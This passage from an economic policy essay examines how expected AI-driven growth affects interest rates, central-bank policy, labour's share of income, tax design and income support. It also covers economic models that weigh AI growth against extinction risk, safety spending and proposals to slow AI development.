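Interest rates might also rise before growth does. According to the financial newsletter Blockworks, Maresca has calculated that one-year rates would rise to between 10 and 16 percent under baseline assumptions. They would rise before any breakthrough because people who expect AI to do most of the work would compete to buy a share of its future earnings. If a government with debt equal to GDP had to renew a third of it at 12 percent instead of 4, its annual interest bill would rise by 2.7 percent of GDP, with no extra growth to pay for it.

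Long-term bonds insure a government against a rise in interest rates, but they usually cost more than short-term debt. If the difference is half a percentage point, the extra interest on debt equal to GDP is 0.5 percent of GDP a year. The government also loses the chance to refinance at lower rates if AI falls short of expectations and rates fall. Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on the probability of a large rise in rates, so this is one debt decision that a better model could change.

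### Three scenarios at the Federal Reserve

Central banks have an easier problem in one respect, because they can reverse a mistake at their next meeting. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described three ways AI could affect the American economy. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

In the best case, AI raises productivity, and both workers and owners of capital share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country stays close to full employment. In the second case, growth is also above average, but some workers displaced by AI struggle to find new jobs, so unemployment rises. In the third, AI falls short of expectations after heavy investment. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more than in the second case. The economy eventually recovers,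 but without the productivity gains.

Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, adds that Warsh thought many other outcomes were possible, probably including the one that will prove most accurate. Warsh gave no growth rates or probabilities for the three cases, so readers can't infer from them how likely the Fed thinks explosive growth is.

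The speech could also mislead because Warsh said "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, explains that President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. When the Fed discusses an "SI-driven expansion", it may mean only that firms are getting good use out of chatbots and coding tools.

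The scenarios can still help officials prepare. In the second, growth is strong while unemployment rises, so officials who look only at GDP would miss the rise in unemployment. In the third, the Fed would need to lower interest rates, and it can work out in advance how it would recognise a slump and how far it could cut.

### How expected growth raises demand before supply

Before becoming chair, Warsh argued that AI would lower costs and inflation and so let the Fed keep interest rates lower. Many other Fed officials now worry that it will do the opposite. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said on 19 November that building data centres was raising demand and inflation, and that any relief from higher productivity would come only "in the future". The Fed is expected to raise its policy rate by a quarter of a point on 8–9 December, from a range of 3.75 to 4 percent (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson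 says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

Both sides could be right at different times. A family that expects AI to make it much richer in five years might buy a new kitchen now, before the extra income arrives. If millions of families do the same, spending rises at once, but the economy can't yet produce more kitchens, so prices rise. To prevent this, the central bank has to raise interest rates until enough people decide to wait.

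The natural rate of interest, written r*, is the interest rate, after inflation, that keeps saving and investment in balance once temporary disturbances have passed. Many economists judge interest rates by the Taylor rule, which starts from r* and gives a higher rate when inflation is above target or the economy is producing more than it can sustain. If people expect to be richer, they save less, which raises r* and therefore the rate given by the rule.

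The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) quantifies this with a simple model of households, firms and a central bank, in which wages and prices adjust slowly. In the model, productivity growth rises by one percentage point a year for ten years. If the rise surprises people every year, costs and inflation fall, and the central bank should cut its rate by about 0.75 points. If everyone knows about it from the start, the central bank should raise its rate by about 0.5 points. The difference of about 1.25 points comes from what people expect, since the technology is the same in both cases.

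In this model, a central bank that ignores the change in r* until inflation appears gets much higher inflation and a more overheated economy, and eventually has to raise rates further than if it had moved early. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, compares the two cases with the 1990s. In the middle of the decade, Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, suspected that productivity was accelerating before the statistics showed it, and argued against raising rates. By 1999 talk of the new economy was widespread, and the Fed raised rates six times in less than a year.

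The argument's most obvious weakness is that it requires households to look far ahead. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, objected that people change their spending habits slowly and that many have no savings to draw on. The Chicago Fed added both features to its model, and the direction of the results didn't change, even when a third of households spent everything they earned. But the model still assumes that the remaining households correctly foresee ten years of productivity growth.

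Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, finds that assumption hardly realistic. He argues in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that people will probably learn about AI's effects as they happen and adjust their spending slowly, which would greatly weaken the early inflation. Extra saving by anxious workers and wealthy owners of capital, as in the models of Maresca and Caballero, would weaken it further.

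Americans' behavior fits neither account neatly. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026), economists at the Minneapolis Fed say they doubt many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. But people aren't saving out of fear either, since the saving rate is near a historic low. Expectations about AI seem to affect spending through the stock market instead, because households spend more when their pension funds grow, even if they have no view about AI's future. American share prices rose by 80 percent between the release of ChatGPT and July 2026, and people typically spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. That adds between half a percent and 1 percent of GDP to consumption.

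Investment also adds to demand, though less than data-centre spending alone would suggest. The five largest builders of data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion in 2027. But private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has fallen. Higher interest rates, which the Fed uses to fight inflation, have probably held back new homes more than new data centres.

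### How much AI has changed the natural rate

Many estimates of r* for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, a permanent one-point rise in the government's interest rate eventually costs 1 percent of GDP a year. The 0.1 points of growth that CBO expects from AI would have a direct effect on the debt ratio about a tenth as large. A finance ministry therefore has good reason to find out what caused the rise in r*.

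Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used bond prices to test whether AI had pushed up the natural rate of interest, r*. They added up the changes in four daily estimates of r* over the three days around each major AI release, and did the same for budget news and Fed meetings. If AI had raised r*, the days around AI releases should account for much of the increase. Instead, r* fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points on those days. Budget news explained about a fifth of the rise, and Fed meetings explained none of it.

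Christensen and Rudebusch's result doesn't independently confirm that AI news lowers yields, because they took some of their dates from Andrews and Farboodi. A three-day window is also short if investors change their minds about AI gradually, between releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in r* a puzzle. A government shouldn't assume that its borrowing costs have risen because a boom is approaching, since it already faces those costs and the boom may not come.

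Lane points out that if AI raises productivity once and then levels off, r* should eventually return to its starting level, but if AI speeds up innovation itself, r* should stay higher permanently. It would take decades to see which has happened. The effect could also differ between countries. If investors move their money from Europe to AI projects in the United States and China, r* could fall in Europe while it rises elsewhere. The European Central Bank and the Fed could then move interest rates in opposite directions even if they accepted the same forecast of world growth. Lane concludes that the overall effect on r* is uncertain and that central banks should respond to data as they arrive.

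The data are also hard to interpret. The Chicago Fed calculates that output per hour in American business has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.1 percent between 2011 and 2019. But output per hour also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, note that total factor productivity adjusted for this has grown by 1.16 percent a year since the start of 2023, hardly faster than the 1.11 percent of the past ten years. An official relying on output per hour might conclude that AI's gains had arrived, but the adjusted measure points mostly to extra demand.

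The Fed may not have to know how large AI's eventual benefit will be before it acts. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan built a model in which firms have to retrain staff and reorganise before a new technology raises productivity. Productivity falls at first, because people are busy reorganising instead of producing, and inflation rises. If the central bank fights inflation aggressively, inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less, and firms adopt the technology almost as fast as they otherwise would. On this account, the Fed can raise rates without giving up much of AI's benefit.

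That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that the technology is nearly useless without reorganisation, so firms reorganise even when borrowing is expensive. Bank lending data provide some support for this. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though their loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. But these firms mostly make computing equipment or sell digital services. A small manufacturer deciding whether to retrain its staff to use AI might be much more sensitive to the cost of a loan.

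Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also simulate a boom that fails. Firms hear that a better technology will arrive in a year and start to prepare for it. When it never comes, firms cut investment, workers earn and spend less, and inflation falls below target. This is close to Warsh's third scenario, and the Fed would have to switch quickly to cutting rates. To do that in time, it needs to know how much firms have invested and borrowed because of what they expect from AI. It can learn this from the banks it supervises.

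## Taxes and income support if labour's share falls

A boom helps the public finances much less if income shifts from wages to capital. Nearly all models of explosive growth predict that labour's share of income will fall, but they differ on whether wages will fall too.

### Wages when output explodes

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, attributes the roughly 20-fold rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution to labour remaining scarce while factories and machines multiplied. Machines that can do any kind of work would end that scarcity.

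Ending it need not make anyone poorer. Suppose people produce 60 units of output, machines produce 40, and each can do the other's work perfectly. If machines multiply until they produce 4,000, labour's share falls from 60 percent to 1.5 percent, but people still earn 60. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise, because people's work becomes scarce relative to everything else. In the standard formula, with a fixed workforce and better technology only for machines, wages rise in proportion to

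output^(1/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With σ at 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold.

Scarce natural resources work against this, since people and machines have to share the same land and minerals. Trammell and Korinek analyse a case in which the owners of natural resources receive a fixed share of income. Each entry in the table is the wage their formula gives after a hundredfold rise in output, with today's wage set to 1.

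| σ | No resource limit | Resources earn 5% of income | Resources earn 20% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If labour's share starts at 60 percent, it falls to 6 percent or less in every cell, while wages end up anywhere from a third of today's level to ten times today's level. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If their share were 5 percent, wages would fall only if σ were above 20, which means machines would have to be almost perfect substitutes for people.

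Robots can also draw investment away from workers. A builder who buys robots may stop buying cranes for the human crew, which makes the crew less productive. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this effect, if equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work, wages rise only if workers' technology improves more than half as fast as robots do.

The speed of automation also matters. Trammell and Korinek summarise a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over every task by some finite date. Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the remaining tasks while plentiful machines do the rest. This raises wages only while there are enough machines, and wages later fall and stay low.

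Suppose existing machines can do four times as much work as the workforce, enough to cover 80 percent of tasks as fully as people cover the other 20 percent. If AI learns to do 90 percent of tasks before anyone builds more machines, some people have to keep doing work that a machine could do, and they can't charge more than the machine costs. If the machines could do nine times as much work as the workforce, people could still specialise in the last 10 percent. Fast automation therefore threatens wages most when investment lags behind it.

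The low final wage in Korinek and Suh's model is much less certain than the initial rise. Trammell and Korinek show that a slightly different production function can match the same data from before full automation and give a completely different wage afterwards. More data on today's economy cannot show which function is right. People may also keep paying for human childcare, sport and religious services, which could keep wages higher than the model predicts.

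### Who gets the extra income by 2030

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labour's share of output falls to about 45 percent and total pay barely changes, even without full automation or explosive growth in the strict sense. Without AI, workers would receive $60 of every $100 of output in 2030, and owners of capital would receive $40. In the scenario, that $100 of output becomes $132.40, of which workers receive $59.80 and owners of capital receive $72.60.

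Labour's share falls mainly because when AI takes over a task, the task's whole wage bill moves to capital, however little the firm saves. If AI does a $100 job for $99, workers lose $100 of pay and the economy gains only $1. Economists call automation that saves this little "so-so automation". The Baumol effect pushes labour's share up by raising the share of spending that goes to the tasks people keep, but in the model of Korinek and colleagues it is too weak to stop the fall.

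Total pay stays steady, but pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent overall, as both wages and employment drop. Pay in all other occupations must therefore rise by about half. Making up the whole fall in cognitive pay would take about a third of the extra income going to capital. Compensating these workers would cost less than that, because some displaced office workers find better-paid manual jobs.

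### Reading the latest American figure

Employee pay and benefits were a record low 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent in the model and doesn't show that most of the fall from 60 to 45 percent has already happened.

Labour's share was also falling long before AI could have mattered. Korinek and colleagues cite research showing that the American share fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. Their equations imply that AI could have lowered labour's share by only about 0.8 points by mid-2026, even if nine tenths of AI use replaced workers and created no new tasks for them. Strong profits unrelated to AI could easily cause a change of that size.

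A sustained fall in labour's share of more than one percentage point a year would be harder to attribute to something other than AI, especially if pay fell mainly in the occupations that use AI most. The modest scenario lowers the share by only 0.6 points by 2030, so the effect may never be detectable in the national figure.

### Moving taxes away from wages

The table shows how a falling labour share affects tax revenue, assuming illustrative tax rates of 30 percent on labour income and 15 percent on capital income. It compares the extreme scenario with one in which labour's share falls just as far but output doesn't grow any faster.

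| | Output | Labour income | Capital income | Tax revenue | Revenue as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24.0 | 24.0% |
| Labour share falls, no extra output | 100 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 21.8 | 21.8% |
| Extreme scenario | 132.4 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 28.8 | 21.8% |

Revenue falls by the same share of output with or without the boom. To bring it back to 24 percent of output, the government would have to raise its tax on capital income from 15 to about 19 percent. But in the extreme scenario, it collects more money than before even if it leaves tax rates unchanged. Tax reform is therefore most urgent if labour's share falls without much growth.

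Consumption taxes are the main alternative. They raise money whether people spend wages or profits, and a country can collect them even if foreigners own the AI systems that displace its workers. The second advantage could matter a great deal. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) says he considers the problem of income distribution most severe between countries.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood see consumption taxes as a main source of revenue while AI displaces workers. If AI systems later absorb a growing share of what the economy produces, taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. For example, if investment rose from 20 to 50 percent of output, consumption would fall from 80 to 50 percent, and a consumption tax at the same rate would raise three eighths less revenue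 as a share of output.

How much a tax on capital reduces output depends heavily on the growth model. The robot economy described earlier grows by 26 percent a year because it invests half its output. If a tax reduced investment by a tenth, growth would fall to about 23 percent, and output after ten years would be 22 percent smaller. In Solow's model, the same cut in investment would eventually lower output by only about 5 percent. A government can use the labour share alone to decide whether to rely less on wage taxes, but to decide how heavily to tax capital, it also needs to know whether machines can drive growth by themselves.

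### Taxing robots and steering innovation

A tax on robots or AI could raise revenue, but its usual purpose is to discourage firms from replacing people. Korinek argues that a tax meant to prevent harm should target the harm as directly as possible. If some AI systems are dangerous, for instance, a government should tax or restrict those systems rather than every machine that does a person's job.

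In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that when redistribution is costly, governments should also steer innovation towards technologies that raise the incomes of the lowest earners. One possible way to do this is to tax robots that reduce those workers' incomes.

Suppose a robot raises a firm's profit by $12,000 a year and lowers a worker's pay by $10,000. If the government could move money for free, it should allow the robot, tax the firm and compensate the worker. But taxes discourage work and investment, so each dollar of compensation might cost society $1.30. Compensating the worker would then cost $13,000, more than the robot adds to profit, and discouraging the robot would be the better way to protect the worker. If the robot raised profit by $30,000 instead, the government should allow it and compensate the worker. The case for a robot tax is therefore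 strongest for "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly, and weakest for the very productive AI that explosive growth requires.

Korinek adds that steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy shrinks. An economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report went further in *Comments from reviewer*. The review is unsigned, but the reviewer mentions working on steering and refers to "Anton" as someone else who does, which suggests that Korinek didn't write it.

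The reviewer took $4 billion a year, roughly the recent annual rise in Bill Gates's wealth, as the most that anyone could consume. Income per person would reach that level in about 46 years with growth of 30 percent a year, compared with at least 600 years at 2 percent. The reviewer asked why we should try to keep people in production if replacing them with machines could make everyone that rich so soon, and suggested that governments could redistribute income during the transition instead.

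The argument is sound if explosive growth is nearly certain and people share its gains, conditions the reviewer called "very big IFs". Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10 percent. AI has advanced a lot since then, but even a probability of 50 percent would leave an even chance that displaced workers never receive the promised gains. Forty-six years is also longer than most careers. Davidson replied to the reviewer that steering could still be worthwhile on balance, because it might avoid unemployment and inequality along the way.

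Political opposition is another reason not to rely on a rich future. In a separate review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones expected workers and owners of older equipment to try to block technologies that made their skills or assets worthless. Governments already struggle with displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. If voters stopped automation halfway, a country could lose jobs without getting the explosive growth.

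The case for steering thus depends on how much firms save by automating, how much redistribution costs and how long people will remain important in production. It does not require explosive growth, and confidence that such growth was coming would weaken it.

### Income support before and after the evidence

A government can pass a law now that starts payments automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The law costs almost nothing if AI has little effect, and it provides help without a new debate in parliament if many people lose their jobs at once. The difficulty is choosing what to measure, as the Anthropic Institute's results for 2030 show.

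| Measure in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

A rule tied to total pay would not start payments in any of the scenarios, because pay gains in manual work offset pay losses in office work. A rule that started payments at 6 percent national unemployment would help in the extreme scenario but not in the substantial one. Even in the extreme scenario, it could fail if office workers accepted pay cuts quickly enough to keep their jobs. Total pay in each group of occupations is a better measure, because it falls both when people lose work and when they take pay cuts.

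Wage insurance does not need a national threshold. It pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10 to 20 percent less. For someone whose pay fell 15 percent from $60,000, covering half the loss for two years would cost $9,000. The programme could start now, since its cost rises only as people need it. Its value depends on how many workers AI displaces and how much pay they lose, and it would be useful even if GDP growth never passed 3 percent.

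A permanent basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, is a much bigger commitment. Suppose it costs 10 percent of GDP today and the payment rises only with inflation. After ten years, it would cost 8.2 percent of GDP if the economy grew 2 percent a year, but 0.7 percent if it grew 30 percent a year. The growth forecast therefore matters a great deal, but a government could wait for the growth before committing to a basic income, provided it already had temporary support and a way to send the payments.

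Waiting is riskier with basic capital, another option Korinek lists, which gives everyone a stake in the economy's capital instead of an income. If a $10,000 stake grew in line with output, it would be worth about $12,200 after ten years of 2 percent growth and $138,000 after ten years of 30 percent growth. The stake would therefore be worth most in a boom that made wages a small part of income.

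Such a stake could also support investment. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an article on Alex Imas's blog, describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation makes wages collapse. Workers then save less, the capital stock shrinks, and later generations are poorer even though today's owners of capital gain. A public fund that invested on workers' behalf could replace some of the lost saving.

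But the government has to pay for the assets whether or not the boom comes, and borrowing the money would add to public debt. Whether this is a good use of public money depends on how likely it is that most income will go to capital and on how much investors already charge for a share of that income. If the government waits until explosive growth is obvious, it will probably have to pay much more for the same assets.

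## How fast to develop AI when growth comes with catastrophic risk

A government can change a bad tax rate later, but nobody could correct a mistake that ended in human extinction. Many AI researchers think advanced AI carries some risk of extinction, and the AI that would raise growth most is probably also the most dangerous. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much of this risk would be worth accepting for a given amount of growth. The answer depends less on the growth rate than on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

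### How many years to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, society has an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, but each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. (In the robot example, δ stood for wear on machines.) Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption per person is then e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever.

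Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because extinction and growth both affect everyone who would otherwise live.

Jones values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, a typical American estimate. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption. So v is about 6 today, and society should start the AI only if it adds more than six percentage points of growth for each percentage point of yearly risk.

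As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra income less. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption (with today's level set to 1). Society should stop when v reaches g/δ, which happens after

T = 1/δ − 6/g

years. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Survivors would be 55 times as rich, but the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

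At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the formula gives a negative number, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody could measure the difference between them. With log utility, then, a government can't use the model to decide whether to run the AI for 40 years or shut it down today.

The result changes completely if extra income loses its value faster, which means a higher θ, the same measure that linked growth to interest rates. Log utility sets θ at 1. With θ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so v reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer. The table shows Jones's results for 10 percent growth and results from the same equations for 30 percent growth, with δ at 1 percent.

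| θ | Growth with AI | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 80 | 26 billion | 55% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 30% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.5% |

With θ at 2, tripling the growth rate extends the best period of use by less than six months.

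### Why infinite riches are worth so little

If θ is 2, well-being can be written as 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level and death counts as zero. Life today scores 6. Becoming 55 times as rich raises the score to 6.98, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, so someone with this θ would refuse to risk more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction for any amount of wealth. With log utility, the same 55-fold gain raises the score from 6 to 10, and further gains raise it without limit.

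Even one in seven is too high, because ordinary growth would produce some of that wealth anyway. Jones's second model accounts for this by assuming that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. Introducing AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting if AI does not change how long people live. Jones calculates the last two columns for 10 percent growth and for a singularity, and the other entries follow from the same formula.

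| Growth with AI | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Immediate singularity | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With log utility, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most people would presumably agree. That is a good reason to doubt log utility for this question, but it doesn't measure θ. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) uses 1.5 as a central estimate of θ from macroeconomics. At that value, the acceptable risk is about 10 percent for 10 percent growth and 17 percent for a singularity.

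With θ at 2, the growth forecast matters to this decision only if the government puts the risk of catastrophe between about 1.5 and 7 percent. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent should refuse AI even if it would bring a singularity, while one that puts it at 1 percent should accept AI that raises growth to 3 percent.

However, people in the same country could reasonably disagree. A year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poorer person, because extra income matters more to them. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run an AI with 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk for about five years, while the average American would not want to run it at all.

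### When AI also makes people live longer

AI that can speed up the whole economy might also cure cancer and heart disease. If it cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 to 200 years. With growth at 10 percent, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when θ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when θ is 3.

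Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". A finance ministry that looked only at forecast GDP would therefore miss most of what makes developing AI attractive despite the risk.

Giving more weight to future generations can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. If the AI brings a singularity but no medical gains, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with θ at 2, since extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same discount rate raises the acceptable risk to 91 percent, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. Without that assumption, the effect is weaker but still present. If the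 same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

These figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could develop the same medicine ten years later at much lower risk, hurrying would save only the people who would otherwise die in those ten years. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work can still reduce the risk. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of the model written for effective altruists, includes such pauses. Its original calculation contained a coding error. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

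### What safety is worth in money

Governments can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year, the most a country should pay to remove the whole risk. If the money removed only a fifth of the risk, the limit would be about 1 percent of GDP a year.

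In a fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on safety work is justified in most cases, even if people place no value on future generations. The best amount depends heavily on the assumptions. An investment blog's summary, *preventing the terminator scenario*, gives 8.3 percent if the risk is half the main estimate, 5.9 percent if safety work removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value their descendants' lives. The last figure exceeds the 17.5 percent of GDP that the American government collects in revenue.

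The basic calculation uses the value of a life, the size of the risk and how much of that risk the spending would remove, but no growth forecast. The reduction in risk is the hardest of these to estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the full cost of such efforts was much higher. One percent of American GDP is roughly 3,000 times that amount. A research field that tried to grow that much in a few years would probably waste most of the money, so a government could reasonably start lower and spend more as it learned what worked.

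### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting can be as useful as spending money if people learn about the danger in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that improves faster than the old one and could spread to every industry, but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. As long as no disaster happens, people gradually become more confident that none ever will.

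In their example, the technology initially has a 20 percent probability of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes twenty years on average to arrive. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8 percent, and after forty, to about 3 percent. If a disaster happens, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and each of these suffers damage worth one to five times its output.

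The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. At 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60 years.

In this model, a more capable technology can warrant slower adoption because it also does more damage, and the damage grows as fast as the benefits. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so waiting a few years gives up only a small part of it, whereas an irreversible disaster could ruin most of it. Safer industries, however, adopt sooner when growth is faster. The formula implies that the first ones adopt after about 9 years instead of 18, while the most dangerous ones wait longer.

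The effect reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, so faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. A regulator therefore needs to know how bad a disaster would be before it can tell whether a higher growth forecast favors faster or slower adoption.

Unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. For example, a social network might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms a whole democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology most heavily where the damage to society most exceeds the damage to the company. Where such precise taxes are impractical, a government could let low-risk industries decide when to adopt the technology and bar high-risk ones from using it until a set date.

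The 40- and 60-year figures are not a timetable for AI. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, 4 percent in the example, so it cannot describe explosive growth. It also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that if early use taught people more, it could make sense to try the technology in a few industries first. This matters for AI because developers find many faults only when they test or use a finished system.

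### When going faster is safer

These models all treat a world without the new technology as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree, because dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. Stopping progress would leave today's risk in place forever if the risk depends on which technologies exist. If that risk were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe would reach 63 percent after a thousand years and keep rising towards certainty.

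Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage. Suppose the world faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe until it develops good defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk is 4.9 percent.

This only helps if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect that. Richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, which is the same rise in v that drives Jones's results. In their model, risk rises at first as people adopt dangerous technologies, then falls as they spend more on protection. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as countries get richer. Long-run survival is possible only if θ is above 1.

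An earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) simulates a world with θ at 1.5 and a current risk of about 0.1 percent a year, and finds a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. If all technologies suddenly advanced by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

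The argument assumes that every technology speeds up together, an important limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss. In their example, dangerous technology accelerates but safety improves only as time passes, and speeding up reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI could produce a milder version of this if it speeds up weapons design while courts and regulators work at their usual pace.

The risk might also come from developing something new rather than from having it. If ten experiments each carry a 1 percent risk, the total risk is the same whether they take ten years or five. But hurried experiments may be more dangerous. If doubling the pace raises the yearly risk from 1 to 4 percent, the total risk rises from 9.6 percent over ten years to 18.5 percent over five.

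Losing control of an AI that helps build its successors looks more like this second kind of risk. Each new model is an experiment, and a faster pace leaves less time to test it. The case for speed is therefore a good argument against halting all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing only the most advanced AI.

### The price of a 75-day wait

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he outlined a law to limit how fast AI improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve later models (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). A government agency could lengthen the wait.

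Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, which is roughly how Jones's first model treats it. But Jones's equations can still show how much safer the wait would have to make the world to justify its cost. Suppose AI would lift growth from 2 to 15 percent a year and the rule postpones this by 75 days, the middle of the range. The loss of output, in logarithms, is

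(0.15 − 0.02) × 75/365 = 0.027

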